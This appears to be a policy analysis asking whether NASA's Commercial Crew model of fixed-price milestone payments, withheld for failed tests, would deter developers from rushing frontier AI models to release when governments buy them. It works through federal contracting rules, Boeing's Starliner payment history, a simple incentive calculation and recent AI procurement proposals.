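# Withholding Payment for Failed Tests: Would NASA's Commercial Crew Contract Model Deter Unsafe Rushing in Government Purchases of Frontier AI?

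## The question and the contract terms it depends on

A government that buys an AI system could agree a price with the developer, write safety tests into the contract, and pay nothing for a test that the system fails. The proposal is modelled on Commercial Crew, a programme run by NASA, the US space agency. In 2014 NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary by the agency's inspector general. Commentators often describe the programme as one in which a failed flight test earned nothing. Supporters of using this model for AI hope that a developer whose payment depends on passing a safety test would establish that its system is safe before putting it on the market.

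How much a failed test would cost a developer depends on the wording of the contract. A test can count as complete merely because it took place, a buyer can accept a product that falls short of its specification, and a fixed price can rise. US federal purchasing rules define most of these terms exactly.

### Who bears an overrun

In a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the price in advance, and the supplier bears any cost above it. In a cost-plus contract, the buyer repays the supplier's allowable costs (those the purchasing rules let it charge) and adds a fee. Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million, but it ends up costing $130 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $100 million, the government pays that amount and the supplier loses $30 million. Under a cost-plus contract with an $8 million fee, the government pays $138 million and the supplier still earns its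 fee.

The government has somewhat more protection in the cost-plus case than the arithmetic suggests. It has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under Part 16 of the rewritten text, the *FAR Overhaul*, a cost-reimbursement contract (the official name for the family that includes cost-plus) has a ceiling. A supplier that spends past the ceiling without approval from the contracting officer, who runs the contract for the government, does so at its own risk. The officer could therefore refuse the extra $30 million, though the agency might then have no finished system. Part 16 also bans fees set as a percentage of cost, because a supplier could earn more by overspending.

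A fixed-price incentive contract is one mixed form. The two sides set a target cost, a target profit, a ceiling on the price and a formula for sharing any overrun. Suppose the target cost is $100 million, the target profit is $8 million, the ceiling is $120 million, and each side bears half of any overrun. If the final cost is $130 million, the supplier's $15 million share of the overrun turns its $8 million profit into a $7 million loss. The price would then be $123 million, but the ceiling limits it to $120 million, so the supplier loses $10 million. Contracting officers can attach a similar sliding formula to technical performance, so a buyer could pay somewhat less for a middling safety result instead of paying everything or nothing. However, the formula can apply only to results measured against a target, not to minimum requirements, which the supplier must still meet in full.

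President Trump made fixed prices the default for federal purchases by executive order in April 2026, and the government wrote the change into Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation on 1 July (*FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52*, 2026). The order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), is based on money and speed rather than safety, since a supplier on a fixed price makes more profit if it controls its costs and delivers quickly. The order also allows that cost-reimbursement can be appropriate for research and for developing major systems before production. Similarly, under Part 16, a firm fixed price, which does not change with the supplier's costs, suits work that the buyer can specify clearly. Officers may use cost-reimbursement only when they cannot define the requirements well enough or estimate the costs accurately enough.

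In an older wording of the rule, *16.202-1 Description*, a firm fixed price puts "maximum risk and full responsibility for all costs" on the supplier. Those costs include testing, so the supplier pays for each extra safety test out of its own margin, whereas on cost-plus terms the government would normally pay for it.

### What a failed test costs the supplier

A milestone payment is part of the price, due when the supplier completes a defined event such as a design review or a test flight. *Subpart 32.10* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) calls these performance-based payments and allows them only on fixed-price terms. The contract must describe what counts as success, and the government must be able to verify it readily. The passage of time or the signing of a document cannot trigger a payment. The contracting officer may not approve payment until the supplier has "successfully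 accomplished" the event.

A withheld payment is a milestone payment that the buyer does not make because the supplier has not met the milestone's conditions. Whether failing a test leads to withholding therefore depends on how the contract defines success. A test milestone could require the supplier only to run the agreed tests and hand over the results, in which case the supplier is paid even if the model fails every test. It could also require the model to stay below a stated level of risk in those tests, and the agency would then withhold payment if the model failed.

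The sum at stake also depends on whether later milestones depend on the test. Suppose a $100 million contract ties $15 million to passing a safety test. If the later milestones are independent of the test ("severable", in the rules' terms), a failure holds up only that $15 million. If they are "cumulative", the officer cannot pay for them until the system passes, so a single failed test can hold up most of the contract's payments. Milestone payments may not exceed 90 per cent of the price, so at least $10 million is withheld until delivery in any case. The payments are also a form of financing, advanced against a finished product, and the government can recover them if the supplier defaults.

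A developer that fails a milestone test may still be paid later. Subpart 32.10 does not bar a second attempt at a milestone. Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers quality, contracting officers ordinarily let a supplier correct or replace faulty work if it can do so within the delivery schedule, usually at no extra cost to the government. In a fixed-price supply contract, they may also charge the supplier for the repeat inspection. A developer that failed the $15 million test might therefore have to fix the fault and pay for retesting, then collect the $15 million late. How much this would hurt the developer depends on how badly it needs the cash.

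Acceptance is the buyer's formal decision that what the supplier delivered meets the contract, after which payment is due. Contracting officers should reject work that does not conform, but for reasons such as economy or urgency they may accept work with a serious fault at a reduced price, once technical staff have advised that it is safe to use and will do its job. They may also accept it on condition that the supplier fixes it by a set date, and withhold at least the estimated cost of the repair. An agency in a hurry to obtain a model could do either.

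Certification is a finding by the buyer or an authority that a system meets its safety requirements. For NASA, it means that a spacecraft may carry astronauts on regular missions. Acceptance concerns only whether the supplier delivered what the contract called for. An agency can therefore properly accept and pay for a test report on a system that nobody has certified, and it can accept an unsafe product if the contract's safety requirements are weak.

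The last of the payment terms, equitable adjustment, is a change to a fixed price to compensate one side for changed requirements, technical problems or delays. The standard clause, *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price* (2026), is narrower and applies when the government orders a change within the general scope of the contract that raises or lowers the supplier's costs or the time it needs. The supplier normally has 30 days from the written order to make a claim. The Public Contracting Institute lists further grounds, among them an official's failure to act on time and a stop-work order that the government later cancels. Under the changes clause, a supplier can claim for a test the government adds, but not for problems the supplier caused itself. If an agency adds a safety test that costs $5 million halfway through a $100 million contract, it should expect to pay about $105 million. This matters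 for AI because researchers keep finding new ways for models to go wrong, so an agency will probably want tests that it did not think of when it signed.

### Buying a model and buying an evaluation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, so nobody can list in advance everything its users will do with it.

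A safety evaluation tests whether such a model has dangerous capabilities, behaves badly, or can do harm despite its safeguards. For capabilities, testers might check whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a computer network by itself. For behaviour, they might give it an ordinary task and see whether it deceives the user or works around a restriction. For safeguards, they try to get the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse.

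A government can buy a model as subscriptions for its staff, as metered access over the internet, or as a version that the developer adapts to the government's work. US contracting officers may now use consumption-based pricing, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). A metered service has no single delivery date to which a large payment could be tied, so a rule about failed tests would have to govern the agency's decision to start or keep using the service.

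It also matters whether the model is a commercial product, which a model already sold to businesses ordinarily would be. Officers generally have to buy commercial products at fixed prices and may not use cost-reimbursement. But the milestone rules in Subpart 32.10 cover only noncommercial purchases. Under Part 46, the government also relies on the supplier's existing quality checks instead of its own inspection and testing until the supplier offers the product for acceptance, unless market custom differs. An agency that buys a ready-made model therefore gets the fixed price by default but has to negotiate for the safety tests. It can do so because Part 16 lets officers use contract types that the regulation does not describe, as long as no statute or rule forbids them. The standard milestone terms fit much better when a developer builds a system specially for the government.

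When a government buys a safety evaluation, it pays an evaluator, an organisation other than the developer, to test a model and report the results. An evaluator that correctly reports that a model is dangerous has done its job, so an agency that withheld the fee over a bad result would be punishing the evaluator for finding it. The fee has to depend on something else, such as whether the evaluator ran the agreed tests on time and documented them well enough for others to repeat. Part 16 includes a contract type close to this, the firm-fixed-price level-of-effort contract, under which the government pays a fixed sum for a stated amount of work, whatever the results. It suits a study whose product is usually a report. Agency heads must now approve the larger contracts of this type, from $10 million upwards at most agencies, though research and development is exempt. The developer of the tested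 model may not be a party to such a contract, and the government would then have no payment to withhold from the developer.

### What a contract might change

Unsafe rushing means releasing or flying a system earlier than its safety evidence warrants, in order to gain money, time or position. Release means making a model available to customers or the public, whether before or after a government accepts it. A developer that launches after three months of thorough testing is not rushing in this sense, but one that launches after two years without investigating a warning sign may well be. Whether an accident occurred does not show whether a developer rushed, because careful builders can have accidents and careless ones can be lucky. To identify a case, an outsider needs to know what evidence the developer had on the day of release and why it went ahead.

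A contract could affect how much a developer tests, when it releases a model, and whether it reports bad results, but it could change one of these without changing the others. A developer might run twice as many tests to satisfy the government and still release on the original date, with half of them unfinished. It might delay release until the government accepts the model, but learn nothing new about the model's safety in the meantime. It might also test more, find something alarming and keep quiet because payment depends on the results. The default contract terms do little to require reporting. The FAR has a standard clause on reporting nonconforming items, which contracting officers use mainly for critical items and those under stricter quality standards, but Part 46 forbids them to include it in contracts for commercial products bought under the commercial procedures. An agency that wants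 the maker of an off-the-shelf model to report bad results would need to write that duty into the contract.

Supporters of the NASA model argue that withholding payment deters rushing, because a developer that is paid only after its system passes will want to know beforehand that the system is safe. Critics reply that the model rewards passing the test rather than safety, because the developer earns nothing for reducing risks that the test misses. Others argue that governments buy too little frontier AI for a withheld payment to matter much compared with what a developer gains by releasing early.

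## How NASA's Commercial Crew contracts paid for tests

After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, its astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian Soyuz capsules. NASA was spending about $450 million a year on Soyuz seats when it chose Boeing and SpaceX to fly its astronauts in September 2014, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA Kicks Off a Private Space Race Between Boeing and SpaceX* (2014). Boeing's price was $4.2 billion and SpaceX's was $2.6 billion for the same set of milestones, and NASA would not discuss why they differed so much.

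Neither Boeing nor SpaceX was guaranteed the full value of its contract. NASA entered $1.976 billion on the award form of its *Boeing Commercial Crew Transportation Capability Contract (CCtCap)* and left the totals for regular missions and "special studies" (extra tests and analyses) to be determined later. It committed to at least two missions and could order up to six, so the rest of Boeing's $4.2 billion depended on later orders. By May 2019, development and test flights made up $2.2 billion of Boeing's contract and $1.2 billion of SpaceX's, according to *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

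To collect the full price, each company had to complete an abort test, an uncrewed flight, a flight with astronauts and certification, and then fly the regular missions. The abort test had to show that the capsule could escape a failing rocket. NASA had not required the uncrewed flight, but both companies proposed one. For certification, Boeing also had to settle 827 verification points with NASA, 597 of them before its first uncrewed flight. Both companies had to show that the chance of losing the crew was no higher than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission.

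### Payment for the test flights

NASA divided Boeing's development work into two deliveries. The first ran from the start of the contract to the design certification review for the crewed flight, where Boeing had to show that its spacecraft met the requirements for carrying a test crew. The second ran from that review to final certification and included the crewed flight. For each delivery, Boeing could claim milestone payments up to the usual limit of 90 per cent, and the rest was due when NASA accepted the delivery.

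Bidders proposed their own milestones, criteria for passing them and payment schedules. NASA's contracting officer alone decided whether Boeing had met the criteria. The milestones were cumulative, so a failed test could delay every later development payment unless the officer agreed to an exception in writing.

Boeing could still collect the payment for a failed test by repeating the test successfully, so commentators who say that NASA would not have to pay for failed tests are only partly right. Boeing also kept what it had earned for earlier reviews and tests, unless it defaulted.

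Suppose a contract allots $100 million to an uncrewed flight, the flight fails, and the supplier spends $300 million and two years on a repeat that succeeds. The supplier collects the $100 million, and any later payments that had to wait for it, two years late. Most of its loss is the $300 million, which it would have paid under any fixed-price contract that required a working spacecraft, even if the flight had no milestone of its own.

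A milestone payment also depends on what the two sides agree to test. NASA OIG found that by 2019 both companies had moved some capabilities out of their uncrewed flights to save time, and that NASA had accepted this. Boeing's fully working abort system and SpaceX's life-support system would first fly with astronauts aboard.

Boeing flew its Starliner capsule without a crew in December 2019 and May 2022, and with two astronauts in June 2024. The first flight exposed serious defects and the second succeeded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Boeing Modify Starliner Contract* (2025). The third capsule returned without its crew because NASA judged it unsafe for them. The contract's general terms do not show whether NASA made, withheld or deferred the milestone payments for these flights. After the 2019 flight, the contracting officer could have withheld payment until the repeat flight,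 decided that the flight had met its criteria, or let Boeing move on to later milestones. NASA treats the detailed prices as proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much money depended on each flight.

In February 2026 NASA classed the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Under the contract, a mishap leads to reports and investigations but doesn't automatically reduce payment, so the classification doesn't settle the question of payment either. One payment connected with the flight is public. In March 2018 NASA paid Boeing $95 million to carry three astronauts instead of two, so that they could stay at the station for six months, but Starliner carried only two when it first flew with a crew.

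Boeing's total receipts give a rough idea of how much money NASA withheld because of the troubled flights. NASA had paid Boeing $2.2 billion by November 2025, according to a news report relayed by the space blogger Zimmerman (2025) in *NASA trims $768 million from Boeing's Starliner contract*. That figure covers development, advances on regular missions, and special studies. Even if the advances and studies came to $700 million, roughly half the price of three missions plus the most NASA could spend on studies, Boeing would have received about $1.5 billion for development. That is most of the development price, paid without a certified spacecraft. Under the original terms, Boeing should still be waiting for at least a tenth of the price of the second delivery, because that portion is due at certification.

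### Who paid for extra tests

Each contract let NASA order up to $150 million of special studies, at labour rates fixed in advance. NASA could use them to assess a possible new requirement, or to run more tests to gain further confidence in a design. It could not use them for work the company already had to do under the fixed price. By May 2019, NASA had ordered $32 million of studies from Boeing and $49 million from SpaceX, including extra parachute tests.

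The parachutes show why NASA wanted such a budget. Years after fixing the prices, NASA was still deciding how much testing it needed to consider the parachutes safe for a crew. In April 2019 SpaceX dropped a test sled to see whether its capsule could land on three parachutes instead of four, and all three failed. SpaceX's instruments also showed that the load on parachutes could be far more uneven than experts had assumed, a problem that affected Boeing's design and the wider parachute industry. NASA required more tests and added money to both contracts for them.

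This arrangement let NASA respond to a new hazard without renegotiating the whole price. It also gave the companies a reason to argue that a test went beyond what they had promised, since NASA would then pay for it. NASA OIG warned that the companies might hesitate to pay for expensive extra tests unless NASA added funds. The programme's own review in 2018 had found that both companies had lean workforces and were reluctant to make expensive, time-consuming design changes.

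An agency buying AI could set aside a similar budget for tests that it cannot foresee when it signs the contract. It would have to carefully define which tests the fixed price covers, or it could pay extra for safety evidence that the developer should have supplied anyway.

### What a failed mission forfeits

For a regular mission, NASA pays in steps, at events such as reviews, the launch and the successful end of the flight. NASA OIG estimated the average price of a seat at about $90 million on Boeing's spacecraft and $55 million on SpaceX's. A Boeing mission with four astronauts would therefore cost about $360 million. Boeing's contract limits how much of that NASA may have paid by each stage:

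| Stage completed | Maximum share paid | On a $360 million mission |
|---|---|---|
| Design certification review for the crewed test flight | 20% | $72 million |
| Vehicle baseline review | 30% | $108 million |
| Mission integration review | 50% | $180 million |
| Certification of the spacecraft | 60% | $216 million |
| Flight readiness review, just before launch | 75% | $270 million |

The final payment, which depends on the mission's success, must be at least 10 per cent of the price, or $36 million here.

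Suppose the mission launches after NASA has paid the full $270 million, and then fails. NASA withholds the final payment, and Boeing also owes it a credit of 15 per cent of the price, or $54 million, normally towards another mission. How much Boeing forfeits depends on how the two sides split the last quarter of the price:

- If $54 million falls due at launch and $36 million at the end, Boeing forfeits $90 million in all and keeps $270 million.
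- If the whole $90 million falls due at the end, Boeing forfeits $144 million and keeps $216 million.

Boeing would therefore keep between 60 and 75 per cent of the price of a failed mission. If the mission met all its primary objectives but missed a secondary one, Boeing would lose only part of the final payment, according to criteria set before the flight.

Once the rocket's engines ignite, NASA has no other contractual remedy for that mission. It gives up the right it had before launch to hold the supplier in default for failing to perform the mission and demand its advance payments back, along with the usual right to have faulty work repeated at no extra cost. A company that never got its spacecraft ready could in principle lose more of its mission payments than one that launched and failed. The company forfeits the same amount if the failure kills the crew, although NASA could still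 terminate the rest of the contract, and the company would face losses outside it.

Under the contract, if a supplier asks to delay a launch beyond the agreed window, NASA can normally seek an equitable adjustment, in this case a lower price or some other compensation. It cannot do so if the delay comes solely from a danger to employees or from the investigation of a failure, provided that the supplier was not at fault. For an investigation, the supplier must also share all its data and keep NASA's place in the launch queue. These exceptions remove one reason to fly before an investigation is finished.

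The contracts also barred payment for the third and later missions until the company had completed its design certification review. NASA added this rule after its inspector general criticised the agency in 2013 for paying cargo suppliers large sums before they had shown that they could deliver. However, the review came before the first crewed flight, so a company that completed it could start collecting money for these missions before it had carried any astronauts.

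### How NASA changed the terms

NASA first paid more than the contract prices in 2016. That September, Boeing offered each of its third to sixth missions at that year's price for a single mission, which was much higher than the per-mission price for a batch of four. NASA's procurement office concluded that the offer did not fit the contract. In December the agency asked Boeing to use the lower prices, but it also asked for faster production and more freedom to move launch dates. It eventually agreed to pay $287.2 million above the fixed prices, or $71.8 million a mission.

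NASA wanted faster production because it feared an 18-month gap between Boeing's second and third missions. Boeing was 13 months late on its design certification review, and under the payment bar NASA could not authorise work on the third mission until Boeing finished that review. The bar withheld money from a late supplier, as NASA had intended, but it also lengthened the gap, and NASA responded by paying Boeing more.

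NASA had some reason to worry. A SpaceX rocket had exploded on its launch pad in September 2016, and a Russian cargo launch failed that December. Senior officials also believed that Boeing could not afford to stay in the programme without the higher prices. But NASA OIG calculated that NASA could have cut the gap to three months by spacing its flights better, and found that the agency had not asked SpaceX for a solution. Five days after NASA committed to the extra payment, Boeing offered it up to five Soyuz seats covering the same period for another $373.5 million, and NASA bought them.

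The auditors questioned $187 million of the extra $287.2 million. NASA firmly rejected their conclusion that it had overpaid, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA "Overpaid" Boeing* (2019) reported. But it accepted all their recommendations, including one to keep to the fixed prices in future orders.

In November 2018 NASA waived the bar on paying Boeing for its third mission, saying both sides needed enough time to meet the target launch date. Payments began a year earlier than necessary, and auditors estimated that this wasted about $43 million of what NASA had paid for faster production. By August 2019 the mission had slipped to November 2022, four years after the payments started. NASA had written the bar to protect itself, so it could waive it whenever the schedule became more urgent.

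In November 2025 NASA and Boeing agreed to cut the firm order from six missions to four, make the other two optional, and fly the first mission without astronauts. NASA told SpacePolicyOnline that the contract was worth $3.732 billion, or $4.456 billion with the options, a difference of $724 million. That is a better estimate of how much the change removed from the contract than the $768 million Zimmerman relayed, which comes from subtracting the same $3.732 billion from a total rounded to $4.5 billion. It works out at $362 million for each optional mission, very close to the price implied by the auditors' estimate per seat.

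The space station was due to retire around 2030, which left NASA little time to use six missions, so the cut was not simply a penalty for failing a test. The agreement also counted the uncrewed flight to test changes to the propulsion system as one of the four missions in the firm order. Zimmerman inferred that NASA would pay for it as a regular mission. If so, NASA took on the cost of a retest that Boeing would otherwise have had to fund.

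In June 2026 NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that NASA had again authorised Boeing missions too early. In its audit summary, the OIG questioned $127.9 million in payments, on top of the $43 million from 2019, because the flights were not certain to take place. The OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* also describes the payments as premature. It includes a smaller example from the cargo programme, where auditors in 2018 questioned $4.4 million that NASA had paid Sierra Space for an additional way of docking its Dream Chaser spaceplane, which is still not certified to fly.

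The auditors advised NASA to defer all payments for Starliner-3, a later mission, until NASA had certified the spacecraft (quoted in Zimmerman, 2026, *NASA's IG*). NASA agreed to this and the other five recommendations (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). The 2014 contract already allowed NASA to defer or cancel mission payments if Boeing failed to make substantial progress.

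Zimmerman took the recommendation to mean that Boeing would have to pay for everything else needed to certify Starliner, and concluded that NASA had cancelled the uncrewed cargo flight. Three months later, NASA announced that it would spend another $359 million on Starliner and that the cargo flight should be ready by December 2026. The new money is for upgrading the spacecraft and certifying new rockets, according to ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026). Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028. NASA's update, *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (Dodson, 2026), also included additional crew missions, less than a year after the agency had cut its order.

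Some of the $359 million may be ordinary payment for new work, since a buyer that asks for a different rocket should expect to pay for it. The upgrades are harder to reconcile with a fixed-price contract, under which a supplier would normally pay to repair its own faults. They include new valves and seals for a spacecraft that had leaked helium and suffered propulsion failures. The published total does not separate the upgrades from the rocket work, so it is unclear how much of Boeing's repair bill NASA took on.

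The new money pays for different work, so it does not strictly break NASA's promise to defer payment for Starliner-3. But it limits what the deferral can achieve, because a supplier that expects extra money for other work has less to fear from a withheld milestone payment.

### Why NASA found it hard to refuse

NASA enforced the fixed price better than it enforced the conditions for payment. By late 2019 the programme was almost three years behind schedule, but the cost of the contracts had risen by no more than 5 per cent. Milestone payments were delayed along with the work, and the auditors did not expect the government to compensate the companies for the delays. By February 2025 Boeing had reported losses of about $2 billion on Starliner. In 2016, 2018 and 2026 NASA agreed to pay a total of about $741 million extra for faster production, a third astronaut, and the upgrades and rocket work.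 Boeing therefore bore most of the cost of its overruns, even if some of that money paid for repairs.

The combined value of the two companies' contracts has grown from $6.8 billion to more than $8 billion. This increase is a poor measure of how much NASA conceded to the companies, because it includes extra flights. SpaceX has flown many more missions than the six in its original order.

NASA supported Boeing mainly because it wanted two American spacecraft of different designs, so that a fault in one would not strand its astronauts. Starliner's 2024 flight gave this policy some support, since the two astronauts it carried up came home on a SpaceX capsule. SpaceX plans to retire its Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule within a few years and concentrate on Starship, which is too big to dock with the International Space Station. Private companies are also building their own stations, which will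 need transport after the current one closes.

A buyer that badly wants to keep a supplier cannot easily convince it that it won't be paid if it fails. NASA officials accepted higher prices in 2016 partly because they thought Boeing might otherwise leave, and in September 2026 the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said NASA had always been committed to seeing Starliner through with Boeing. Wanting to keep Boeing seems to have affected NASA's judgement of safety too. According to The Space Review, Isaacman said in February 2026 that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and put the crew at risk.

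An agency buying AI would be in a stronger position to withhold payment if it could easily switch to another developer's model. If it had built its work around one model, or wanted to keep a second developer in business as a safeguard, it would face the same pressure to pay as NASA did.

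## The case that withheld payment makes developers test before they release

A developer that is paid only if its model passes a safety test has a reason to find and fix the model's faults beforehand. It will put off the test for as long as it gains more from the extra work than it loses by waiting. Parts of this argument come from NASA officials who promoted fixed-price contracts for spacecraft, and others from researchers and campaigners who want governments to use their purchasing to make AI safer.

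### What NASA's advocates claimed

NASA tried milestone payments on cargo before it used them for astronauts. Its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme (COTS), which ended in 2013, invested about $788 million in companies developing rockets and capsules to supply the space station. In NASA's final report on the programme, Michael Griffin, the administrator who started it, compared the arrangement to building an expensive custom home. The builder gets a little money at the start and a payment for completing each stage, such as the foundation or the roof, but isn't paid in full until he hands over the house.

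Alan Lindenmoyer, who managed COTS, described its terms in a 2010 paper that NASA reprinted in the report. As in the later crew contracts, NASA paid a fixed sum for each milestone once the company had met that milestone's success criteria. The company had to raise the money for the work in advance. SpaceX's agreement at that time had 22 milestones worth up to $278 million, an average of about $13 million each.

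Lindenmoyer argued that these terms gave companies an automatic incentive to finish within budget and "as soon as possible". In slides on the programme's lessons, NASA also credited fixed milestone payments with controlling costs and limiting delays. Neither claimed that the payments made companies more careful, and wanting to be paid soon could make them less so. The argument that the payments encourage caution depends on the success criteria. A company that fails to meet them must redo the work at its own expense, so the quickest way to get paid may be to prepare properly and pass the first time.

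COTS also put less pressure on companies to hurry than Lindenmoyer's phrase suggests. NASA first defined the milestones as events without dates and later added dates for planning. It could not end an agreement just because a milestone was late if the company was making reasonable progress. A company could therefore take another month to test and still be paid. An AI contract with a strict deadline would not have this advantage.

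Advocates also like milestone payments because they need less supervision, an argument made in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A 2006 NASA program shows how government can move at the speed of startups*. In 2010, 14 NASA staff and the equivalent of about ten technical specialists were managing seven agreements. That would appeal to an agency with few people who understand AI. But the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, wrote in 2013 that the fixed-price agreements were only part of the reason COTS succeeded. It also credited good management, well-qualified technical representatives and the right amount of information from the companies. When NASA moved on from cargo to astronauts, it went back to conventional contracts so that it could supervise safety more closely instead of relying on the payment terms.

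### What another month of testing is worth

Economists would describe the developer's choice as a comparison between a better chance of passing and the cost of waiting. Let p(t) be the chance of passing after t months of extra testing, P the payment for passing, F the cost of a failed attempt, and D the cost of a month's delay. The developer's expected gain is then:

p(t) × P − (1 − p(t)) × F − D × t

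Another month of testing raises p, provided the developer repairs the faults it finds. Each percentage point makes the developer more likely to earn P and less likely to lose F. The month is therefore worth the rise in p multiplied by both sums together, and the developer should wait when:

rise in p × (P + F) > D

Suppose a developer will be paid $200 million if its model passes, failing would cost it $20 million on top of the lost payment, and another month of testing would raise its chance of passing from 0.70 to 0.85. That month is worth 0.15 × $220 million, or $33 million, to the developer, which will wait only if the delay costs less than that.

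Later months are usually worth less, because the developer finds the easy faults first. If the chance of passing continued to rise as in this invented example, the value of a month would fall quickly:

| Extra month | Chance of passing | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 to 0.85 | $33.0 million |
| Second | 0.85 to 0.92 | $15.4 million |
| Third | 0.92 to 0.95 | $6.6 million |

A developer that loses $10 million for each month of delay would test for two extra months before making its attempt. One that loses $20 million a month would test for one extra month. One that loses $40 million a month would make its attempt immediately, with a 30 per cent chance of failing.

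Without the withheld payment, the incentive to test would be much weaker. If the government paid the $200 million whether or not the model passed, the developer would have only the $20 million failure cost to avoid, and the first month would be worth $3 million instead of $33 million.

The calculation assumes that a developer that fails loses the $200 million permanently. In practice it could usually try again and collect the money later. If it were sure to pass six months later and its cost of capital were 10 per cent a year, the delay would cost it about $10 million. With the $20 million failure cost, it would have $30 million at stake, and the extra month of testing would be worth only $4.5 million. To get most of the benefit that supporters expect, a buyer would have to limit second attempts or pay less for them. Paying half price for a pass on the second attempt, for example, would raise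 the value of the month to about $19 million.

### Proposals to buy AI this way

The proposal closest to NASA's model is in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). The advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, wrote to President Trump in May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Carson recommended that the government give federal contracts only to developers that had completed a pre-deployment evaluation and received a "greenlight for release". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models under voluntary agreements, would develop the evaluation methods.

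The rule would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Carson wanted the tests to cover at least cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. According to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026), the government would withhold contracts from models that failed.

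A developer that fails a test under a milestone contract loses one payment, but under Carson's plan it could not sell the model to the government at all, so P in the formula would be the profit from all the federal contracts it might have won. The plan also connects the government's decision to the model's release, whereas an ordinary purchase contract would only determine whether the agency pays.

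In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that agencies could still make the process a condition of winning contracts. They could award contracts only to developers that took part, or give those developers a better score. Under a scoring system, a developer that skipped the process might still win on price, so it would have less reason to take part.

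Tillipman also describes how the Department of Energy already ties payment for AI to a model's behavior. The department treats compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles as material to whether a supplier can win a contract and be paid. The principles concern political bias, not dangerous capabilities, but the example suggests that an agency could write a similar clause about safety without a new law.

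Other writers would use purchasing more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that governments require independent audits before they buy AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. The buyer would state which risks the audit must cover, how much assurance it must give and who may carry it out. The paper concedes that even strong purchasing rules are unlikely to deal fully with the risks of frontier AI, partly because some developers sell nothing to governments. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which is about AI in the Global South, calls procurement a "powerful instrument" for demanding tests and incident reports. It also argues that purchasing rules tend to survive changes of government better than separate AI laws do.

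Some proposals would pay for safety work directly, without the government buying a model. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, suggests prizes and advance market commitments for safety hardware, such as devices that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy or subsidise a product that nobody yet makes, as Pinsent (2024) explains in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines that met preset standards of safety and effectiveness, and three vaccines had qualified by 2020.

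Delaney argues that paying after the work is done means paying only for work that proved valuable. *pulling on ai safety with money*, an entry in an essay contest about how to spend the OpenAI Foundation's money, makes a similar case for using the profit motive. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that CAISI lead prize competitions for AI verification technology, with money from philanthropists.

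The same formula would apply to these schemes, with P as the prize or the promised purchases. They would give companies a reason to invent safety tools, but a developer could ignore the prize and release its model whenever it liked. They also depend on investors believing the promise. Rocketplane Kistler, one of the first two companies in COTS, told NASA it could not raise enough private money because NASA would not commit to buying flights later.

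### Why the developer may have more at stake than the payment

Supporters also argue that the company best able to find a fault should bear its cost. A developer knows how it trained its model and which problems its staff have noticed, while a buyer sees mainly the finished product. NASA followed this reasoning in COTS by stating what it needed and leaving the companies to work out and check most of the detailed requirements, although it kept close control of the rules for approaching the space station.

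*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives this argument some support. In its economic model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, and the developer benefits from making it safer only through the fees it negotiates with them. Because those fees reflect only part of the benefit, the developer may spend too little on safety. Setting a minimum level of safety raises its spending.

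A payment that depends on passing a test resembles a minimum safety requirement, though it binds only developers that want the government's money. Tsoy also considered making the developer liable for accidents and found results similar to those of the original model. That suggests a buyer would gain more from requiring a certain level of safety than from only making the developer pay for accidents. But in the model, a strict minimum lowers profits and might drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, not catastrophes.

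Failing a public test could also damage a developer's reputation. If news of a failure cost it $100 million in lost business, F in the earlier example would rise from $20 million to $120 million, and the first extra month of testing would be worth $48 million instead of $33 million. This effect depends on other customers hearing about the failure. After the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tillipman cites. The benchmark for deciding which models the order covers is classified. A public catalogue of methods and findings, proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make a failure harder to hide while leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details.

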